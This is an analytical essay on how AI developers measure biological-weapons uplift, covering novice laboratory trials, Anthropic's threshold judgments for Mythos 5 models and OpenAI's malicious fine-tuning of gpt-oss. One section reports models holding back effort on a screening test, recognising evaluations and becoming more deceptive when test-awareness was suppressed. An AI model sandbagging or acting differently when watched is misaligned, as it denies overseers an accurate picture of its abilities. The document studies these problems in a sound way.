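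AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) with and without AI. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. On SecureBio's pathogen test, novices scored 41 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without it, while experts scored 31 per cent. On its test of routine molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and experts scored 33 per cent.

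The exception was a long virology problem, on which the group without AI scored slightly higher, 58 per cent against 53. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants did not have to find it, a task AI might have helped with. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

Much of the improvement probably came from people passing on the model's answers. On most of the sets, the best models scored higher alone than novices did with their help, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A correct answer from the model is enough to complete a task on a written test, but in a laboratory the person still has to recognise that the answer is correct, apply it to their equipment and notice when something goes wrong. The two studies are therefore compatible, since AI can give beginners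 far better answers without making them much better at finishing an experiment.

### Smaller and older studies

The other public comparison in a real laboratory is a pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with AI and one without it completed every stage on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

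With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and argue that such studies should focus on how AI changes people's behaviour. They noticed, for example, that an earlier multimodal version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

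They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. If AI has a large effect, even a few successes will stand out. But a moderate effect is very hard to detect when hardly anyone in either group succeeds, as the Active Site trial showed. Also scoring intermediate steps, which both teams favour, partly avoids this problem.

The early planning studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from AI (P = 0.64 in RAND's study), but they are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's study compared only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023.

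*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer planning study, in which Amazon tested one of its own models before release. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recruited people with a little relevant education, and specialists who didn't know which participants had used the model graded their plans. Plans made with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

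Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Anthropic has run small trials in which experts used newer models, but those measured written work.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The most common explanation for the Active Site result is that the models gave adequate instructions but the beginners lacked the tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, to follow them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

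The DNA assembly task begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which people can do entirely at a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI arm had chosen correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that some people then used the wrong ones. The original count had made the hands-on work seem to be the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 completed the task.

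The success rate for the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 out of 56). The rate for a typical beginner is probably lower than 41 per cent, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The models in the trial often gave wrong advice at the computer stage. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

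This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial. Developers can fix bad advice by building a better model, and to some extent they already have. But hands-on skill remains an obstacle, since more than half of the people who made the right choices still failed. The reanalysis does not directly measure how many people would finish with a 2026 model, because nobody has repeated the experiment.

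### Do the results understate or overstate the danger?

People who find the trial reassuring can point to its generous conditions. Participants had a free, fully stocked laboratory, 156 hours to use it and models without safety classifiers. Active Site left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and linking the separate steps. It also chose a virus that is generally simpler to produce than influenza. Even so, about 94 per cent of participants failed. If AI adds little under these conditions, it seems unlikely to enable a beginner to complete a real weapons project, which would be longer and secret.

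A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports that the result led several people who had expected otherwise to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Experts had also disagreed widely about what untrained people could do with the internet alone, and the trial measured this.

Others think the trial understates the danger. The participants were students who worked fixed hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker could spend months learning and would also learn to use AI well. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a model may need a photograph to diagnose a failed experiment. Both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. However, people who used AI more intensively were not clearly more successful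 at cell culture, so more practice might not have helped much.

Complete novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the benefit of AI may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with a biology degree can ask a precise question and spot a bad answer. METR also calls for trials with teams of experts, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success in novel research is harder to define.

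The trial cannot support a general claim that AI adds little biological risk, as its sceptics rightly point out. But their objections mostly give reasons why the effect might be larger under other conditions, without showing that it is. The best available estimate is still that mid-2025 models give untrained people a modest benefit.

No trial can turn such an estimate into a probability of attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to estimate the change in risk. They predicted that a fivefold benefit from AI in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed judgement that nobody can check against data, but it suggests that forecasters expect obstacles outside the laboratory to offset much of any gain in skill.

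### Trials take longer than model releases

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR argues that finding people who can organise such a trial is a bigger problem than money, since it estimates that the benchmarks VCT and LAB-Bench cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. A trial with 320 people per arm would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but less in practice because many costs are fixed.

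Time is the more serious constraint, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A developer that waits for a trial of each model will get the results after it has replaced the model. Four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory, and the team published about six months after the last session, when Anthropic had already moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

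METR proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using benchmarks to test individual models in between. In a period of particular concern, a trial could run continuously, with new participants trying new models as they appear. This would suit a model that the developer hosts, because the developer can tighten safeguards if the results are concerning, but not an open-weight model, whose developer needs the relevant trial results before publishing the weights.

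An evaluation plan that relies on standing trials must also specify which results apply to newer models. If a trial finds that AI gave little benefit, that result should no longer apply once a new model clearly outperforms the ones tested, so a developer should not use the 2025 result to clear a model released in late 2026. A finding of substantial benefit should apply to every model that is at least as capable, until a new trial contradicts it. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to identify exactly where AI helps people, then turning those moments into tests that a developer can run on every model. Evaluators could build the first tests from the Active Site transcripts by putting the participants' own muddled questions to a new model and having specialists grade its advice.

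The plan should also state in advance how large a benefit would require stronger safeguards, because that determines the size of the trial. If a developer would strengthen safeguards in response to a doubling, a trial with 77 people in each arm is too small to rule one out. METR adds that safeguards can take months to build, so a developer should start on them before a trial shows they are needed.

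## How Anthropic judged the biological capabilities of Claude Mythos 5

Laboratory trials take longer than the time between model releases, so a developer usually has to judge a new model from benchmarks, short exercises and expert opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, describes one such judgment from the first tests to the final decision. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and is available only to a small number of vetted partners. The capability tests were designed to measure the underlying abilities, which are the same in both forms.

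### Helping novices and replacing experts

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to create or obtain, and deploy, known kinds of weapons. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

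A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm. Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team whose project would normally require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The model has crossed CB-2 if the team could use it instead of recruiting that specialist to complete the whole project, including designing the agent, checking that it works, formulating it and spreading it.

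A model reaches CB-1 if it gives significant help, but it reaches CB-2 only if it can replace a specialist. A model that made a team of experts twice as fast would stay below CB-2 if the team still needed its specialist.

Anthropic assigned each test to one threshold or both:

| Test | Threshold | Anthropic's mark | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Both | None given | Two biology experts rated it at or above a knowledgeable specialist |
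| Defensive tabletop exercise | Both | None given | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Catastrophic-scenario trial | CB-2 | None given | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Long-form virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Gene-synthesis screening | CB-1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of people, then the best person | Above the 75th percentile |
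| Virus shell prediction | CB-2 | Score of an existing protein model | Above it |

Anthropic set numerical thresholds only for the automated tests, although it based the CB-2 decision mainly on the exercises with people.

### What experts and small teams found

Anthropic used two red-teaming panels, its own and one from the consultancy Deloitte. The specialists tested the model across the whole process of developing a weapon and scored how useful it was and how feasible the resulting plans were. They said the model made expert research faster and broader. Several said it gave design help that few people could provide on demand, though this help stayed within the limits of published knowledge.

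The same reviewers found serious weaknesses. The model chose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it offered optimistic plans that it withdrew when reviewers challenged them. It also made occasional errors that would have ruined a project if uncaught. The Deloitte panel noticed that it often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. Reviewers rated most of the scenarios as feasible, but they had developed those scenarios themselves with the model.

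In the catastrophic-scenario trial, five teams of three planned an attack on paper. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high help at most stages, and the least help with acquisition and production. Stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no group that worked without the model. Its parallel chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. Without such a comparison, the biology trial can show how good the plans were, but any estimate of how much the model contributed to them is an opinion.

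Anthropic considers the results of the tabletop exercise, run by the outside group Frontier Design, the strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. The task was defensive, which avoided the danger and the refusals that a weapons task brings. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered form of the rice blast fungus. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

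Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average estimate of 72.5. If a general microbiologist with access to a model can match a leading authority on the disease, the model has replaced scarce expertise for at least that task.

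Six teams are too few to be sure of this. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also used Mythos 5, so the exercise could not measure how far the generalists would have trailed without it. The graders estimated the figure of 40 to 95 days, since nobody timed a team working without AI. The result is good evidence that the specialists had no overwhelming advantage, but they may still have had a smaller one.

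### What the automated tests added

The two long-form virology tasks require the model to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end, which tests something closer to planning than separate questions do. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the research company Signature Science, and considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task but 0.77 on the other, where Claude Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 and Opus 4.7 0.82.

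Anthropic compared the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter ones, often skipping small steps that earned marks. It therefore did not treat the lower score as a loss of ability. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a model's writing style can determine whether it reaches a fixed threshold. A plan that attaches consequences to a score of 0.80 has to specify who may judge that a score of 0.77 understates a model's ability, and on what evidence.

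DNA synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's screening test measures whether a model can design fragments that pass such checks and would assemble into a pathogenic virus. Mythos 5 met the test's criteria for 2 of 10 pathogens, well below the 10 that Anthropic set as its "low concern" level. The grading is automatic, and Anthropic is not confident that differences between models on this test would hold in the real world.

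Two other tests, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, use harmless sequences to measure skills that a designer of new biological agents would need. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

In the first Dyno test, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic measures the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks all the sequences in the right order and about 0 when its ranking is no better than random. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 leading American specialists in machine learning for biology.

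Mythos 5 made eight attempts. Its average score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants on design and the 90th on prediction. One of its designs scored higher than the best human design. Anthropic concluded that the model matches top American specialists on this kind of short, well-defined problem.

The second Dyno test uses 1,000 altered versions of the shell of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry DNA. The model estimates whether each version will assemble correctly. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random working shell above a random faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5. The threshold is the score from a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model trained on protein sequences. Every Anthropic model tested since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has beaten that threshold, so it no longer separates strong models from weaker ones.

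The test was still informative because Anthropic repeated it with different resources. In some runs, it supplied training data from a different type of the virus, which could mislead a model that relied on the data too heavily. Earlier models did worse with this data than by reasoning alone, while Mythos 5's results stayed stable. Anthropic had previously treated the earlier models' weakness as a sign of poor scientific judgment, so it counted the improvement towards CB-2.

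Anthropic describes these sequence tests as necessary but insufficient. A model that fails them would probably struggle to design a novel agent, but passing only shows that a model can solve a well-defined problem with a clear score. A real project would have many steps and no quick way to find out whether a design works.

### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 uncrossed

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities by default because it had been unable to rule them out for several weaker models. It would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise. The automated scores supported this decision but did not determine it.

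On CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short but described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It placed the model near the border and thought that substitution for world-class experts might already be possible in a few areas. On the other side, it considered two weaknesses disqualifying:

- **Ideas.** The model reliably recombined and extended published work but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. When it did go further, users needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.
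- **Strategic judgment.** The model accepted the user's framing, carried out plans whose flaws it had detected and missed how errors add up over a long project.

Anthropic also could not build and test the designs, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. It gave less weight to impressive scores because AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tasks. Anthropic says it knows this pattern best from software engineering and believes it extends to biology. The Active Site trial offers some support, since novices there did far worse in the lab than one might have expected from models' scores on written tests. But the people in a CB-2 scenario would be experts, who can make better use of a model's advice.

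The wording of the threshold also strongly affected the judgment. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Such significant help would meet a standard like CB-1's, but CB-2 requires replacement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new threshold covers only models that substitute for scarce expertise and omits other ways a model could make such weapons more likely. His objection is strong for Mythos 5, because a model that helps a capable team succeed is dangerous even if it doesn't replace the team's specialist, and Anthropic's own findings suggest that Mythos 5 would help such a team.

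Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable under the threshold as written. The threshold covers a whole project, while the tabletop exercise showed possible replacement on one short planning task. The reasoning is harder to test than the conclusion because Anthropic never said how original or well judged the model's work would have to be to meet the threshold.

### From subject experts to the Responsible Scaling Officer

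Anthropic first tests several versions of a model during training, and it also uses evidence from outside evaluators. Its subject experts write up the findings on capabilities, and colleagues give feedback. The analysis then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how the new model affects the company's risk assessment.

This gives one identifiable official the decision and separates the decision from the people who ran the tests. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 decision leaves out who gave feedback beforehand and whether anyone disagreed with the experts, which would be useful to know because the judgment was close. The officer also works for Anthropic, so although outside evaluators can supply evidence, the company that wants to release the model makes the final decision.

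The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. However, Anthropic may go into less detail about whether a model crosses a threshold if the company already has the safeguards needed to keep the risk low.

### From Claude Opus 4 to overall risk reports

Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the capability threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It still applied the ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons misuse and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

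*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* compares Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Mythos 5. Anthropic added safeguards in both cases, although neither model had clearly crossed a capability threshold. With Opus 4, it acted as though the model had crossed. With Mythos 5, it declared that the model had not crossed CB-2 and chose which extra measures to take, including new filters on Fable 5's biology answers.

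The difference probably matters more for security than for ordinary users. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security controls for Mythos 5, but acknowledged that a highly capable state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. A state with a weapons programme is also the kind of user that could benefit most from a model near CB-2, so the filters on Fable 5 do little against the most serious version of the threat.

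Anthropic changed the policy between these two decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, explains that version 3.0 puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on assessing overall risk. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, Anthropic adopted this version in February 2026 and first applied it to Mythos Preview. The company now publishes regular risk reports that consider all its models, safeguards and threat scenarios together. A new model's system card then explains how that model changes the assessment.

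SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) states that the August report is 186 pages long and that reports appear every three to six months. Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to an article on Webull. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company has no plans to release it. An evaluation plan that set deadlines only by release dates would never require testing such a model.

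Overall assessments suit the evidence better than pass-or-fail thresholds. Tests seldom show a clear line between safe and dangerous, and a weakly safeguarded model just below a threshold may pose more risk than a strongly safeguarded one just above it. However, outsiders find an overall assessment much harder to check. Anyone can see whether a score is above 0.80, but a verdict of "low" risk depends on many judgments, and Anthropic redacts parts of the public report.

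The essay on biorisk thresholds proposes intermediate warning levels, which could keep some of the clarity of a threshold. For instance, Anthropic could define a level for models that substantially speed up expert teams but do not replace specialists, and commit in advance to safeguards for that level. Mythos 5 would have met that description, and outsiders could then have checked whether the company kept its commitment.

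### Models that hold back or recognise a test

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for the red-teaming, the scenario trial and the automated CB-1 tests, so that refusals would not lower the results. It did not directly compare that version with the finished model, but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities.

Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing a task or limiting its effort. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to check 2,440 test transcripts, including 1,700 from automated biological tests, for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or weak effort. A researcher then read the flagged transcripts. In six of them, the model considered refusing a dangerous biology task but decided to do it. In two others, both from the gene-synthesis screening test, it stated that it would not try very hard to get past the screening.

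These eight cases make up about 0.5 per cent of the biological sample. The true rate could be higher, since the check relied on another Claude model to spot the behaviour, and a model may hold back without writing that down. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. In the cases it found, the reluctance did not clearly make the answers worse, and it expects that human red-teamers would have noticed and overcome any reluctance. The tabletop exercise and the Dyno tests also involved harmless tasks, which gave the model little reason to hold back.

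That last argument applies more to the evidence in favour of CB-2 than to the evidence against it, because the harmless tasks produced many of the model's most impressive results, while much of the evidence of its weaknesses came from red-teaming weapons scenarios with the helpful-only version. If that version was less able or less willing than the finished model, the tests would have made Mythos 5 look safer than it was.

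Recognising a test can lower or raise a model's score. The usual worry is that a model might hide what it can do so that it avoids stricter safeguards. In one of Anthropic's examples, though, the helpful-only model identified the screening task as a probable evaluation and used that as a reason to help. This probably made its score higher than it would have been if the model had treated the request as real.

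Anthropic also interfered with the model's internal representations of being tested, to see how it would behave if it were less aware that it was being tested. In one version, the model became more deceptive and more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Its willingness to assist with chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction stayed low in every version. These results are useful evidence about the finished model's behaviour, but they cannot show whether the model did its best on a capability test.

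Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

### The September assessment of Mythos 5.1

Three months later, Anthropic reached the same CB-2 verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, reports modest gains over Mythos 5 and scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on the long-form virology tasks, both above the threshold. Anthropic found that the main weaknesses remained and kept the expanded biological safeguards.

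Anthropic repeated the crop disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design and Anthropic interpret this as a small remaining advantage for specialists, who noticed technical details that the model had missed. Because so few teams took part each time, the new result is compatible with the June one.

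One of the June weaknesses had largely disappeared. Reviewers had complained that Mythos 5 invented citations, but Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Instead, it occasionally misrepresented the findings of real papers, which only someone familiar with the field is likely to notice. Anthropic counted this as evidence against CB-2, along with the model's habit of presenting guesses as firm figures and ignoring practical limits such as laboratory space. If a verdict depends on a list of weaknesses, the developer has to recheck the list for every new model, because some weaknesses may last only a few months.

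Critics accepted the overall conclusion but questioned the evidence behind it. They objected first to the small number of experts. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading one. Two chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 and a third chemist gave it a 0, so one more reviewer could change the overall result considerably. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

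The critics also suspected that Anthropic gave the model too small a computing budget on the RNA task. People had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens of output cost $40. That is probably much less than a specialist would charge for the same work, so a well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at a million tokens.

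Anthropic's other results partly support this objection. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a day of tool use, two million tokens and eight earlier reports to learn from. The earlier reports may explain part of the gain, so Anthropic would need to vary only the budget to find out how much it matters. But a higher RNA score alone would not have changed the verdict, because Anthropic based it on the model's weak ideas and judgment.

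The most important objection is that Anthropic describes no outside body that reviewed all the biology evidence and reached its own conclusion on CB-2, although Frontier Design ran the tabletop exercise and Dyno graded the sequence tasks. By contrast, METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research and reported findings consistent with Anthropic's. When a verdict depends on interpreting experts' comments, an independent review would be more valuable than another test score. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms.

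Red-teamers had again used a helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspected that this version showed some of the weaknesses more strongly than the finished model did. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, so it kept its conclusion, but with modestly reduced confidence. An evaluation plan could require at least some expert testing on the finished model, using harmless tasks that do not trigger refusals.

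Anthropic also changed some of its tests. It plans to retire the gene-synthesis screening test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work biologically. The two cards also define "high concern" on that test differently. In June, a model reached it by evading all the screening methods for one pathogen, but in September it had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens by all methods. The difference did not affect the outcome, since Mythos 5.1 met the criteria for only one pathogen on any method. Still, a binding plan should require the developer to record and justify such a change, because it makes a "high concern" result much less likely.

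### What would count as crossing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from new tabletop exercises, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). A team with a phage expert wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic still found pervasive failures of judgment, such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

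Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for the reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5 in June was 72.5 days, but that was for the crop disease task, so the drop to 15 days does not mean that the newer model helps less. Anthropic could track progress more reliably by repeating one task with every major model, in addition to any new tasks.

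Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asks which higher numbers would have changed it. He doubts that this method will give advance warning if someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. Anthropic could answer his question by specifying, before it tests the next model, which results would count as crossing CB-2. These might include most expert reviewers giving the model a 4, or generalist teams matching specialists on several unrelated tasks.

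## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

Anthropic responded to its doubts about Mythos 5 by adding filters to the public version, which it can tighten at any time. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that option. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models, in August 2025. Open-weight models spread quickly. Five of the ten most downloaded text models on the repository Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI.

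### Why a test of the released version is not enough

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates only describe the version the developer released. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, either to stop refusing or to get better at the dangerous task itself. Even a well-meaning research group that improves a model's general biology skills and shares the result may make it more useful to an attacker.

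Test results for the released version of gpt-oss can be misleading. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20 per cent. The released version scored zero because it refused every question, but a retrained copy scored higher than the experts.

In its 2026 study, RAND cheaply removed refusals from open-weight models that were close to frontier models in capability, so doing so does not require a laboratory like OpenAI's.

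### Training a copy for the worst case

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore tried to do what an attacker would do. They trained one copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. They trained another both to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist material and practice at searching the web. They call this malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. OpenAI did not release the retrained copies, and the paper describes the procedure only in outline.

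The result depends on which attacker the developer assumes. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This is the right assumption for an open-weight model, even though such a group is far more capable than a novice, because one skilled group can retrain the model and novices can then download the retrained version.

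Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from web browsing. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release, so there may have been little general ability left to bring out. It had also reduced the amount of biological material in the original training data, a method more familiar from biological AI models. Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the scores.

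"Worst case" overstates what the method measures. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete and that they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The retrained copy shows what one expert team achieved with mid-2025 techniques, so its scores are a lower bound on what others could achieve later.

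### How the retrained model compared

OpenAI ran four biological tests of its own. It compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, its closed reasoning model, and with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
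| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose answers that depend on unwritten know-how | Better by one point | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had aimed some of the extra training at this weakness.

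OpenAI also worked with SecureBio to run four outside tests, including a text-only part of VCT. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The lead over DeepSeek may be real, but it is not well established. The tests have roughly 470 questions in total, and by the method used earlier for VCT scores, a gap between two models on that many questions would have to be about 4 to 6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

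OpenAI gave extra training to its own model but not to the others in these comparisons. DeepSeek or Kimi might have scored higher after the same training. Because the unequal training made it easier to find a difference, the finding that gpt-oss added little is more convincing.

TroubleshootingBench was the only one of the four tests on which gpt-oss clearly went beyond what other open models could already do. Even the version without extra biology training beat them. OpenAI built the test from procedures that scientists had used but that could not be found online, so it measures practical knowledge that a search engine cannot supply. It is arguably the most relevant of the four to an untrained attacker.

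OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before release the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's High level in biology, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both. It based the second answer on test results, because on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

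### High, Critical and who decides

The High level comes from the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that OpenAI first published in December 2023. It has two levels for biology:

- **High**: the model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.
- **Critical**: the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a threat without human intervention.

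OpenAI's High and Critical levels are close to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, although a model only has to enable an expert to reach Critical, while it has to replace one to reach CB-2. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the current version, under which a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. For an open-weight model, a High rating should in practice rule out publication, because OpenAI could not keep the safeguards in place.

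The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process. For gpt-oss, the group reviewed the retraining tests and concluded that the model had not reached High. This arrangement separates advice from decision more clearly than Anthropic's does, but everyone with a formal role is still part of the company that wants to release the model.

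In June 2025, OpenAI executives warned that coming models would probably reach the High level, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI first applied that level in July, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse and carry out tasks, as High in biology. The rating was precautionary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

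That precaution makes the decision to compare gpt-oss with o3 more important. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scored below o3 was presumably below High too. But o3's scores do not show where the threshold lies, and Wallace and colleagues did not include ChatGPT agent in their biology comparison, so readers cannot tell how far the retrained gpt-oss was from the system OpenAI had just decided to treat as High. That distance matters because gpt-oss had to stay below the threshold permanently, with whatever tools people later attached to it.

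### When a release adds little to what is already public

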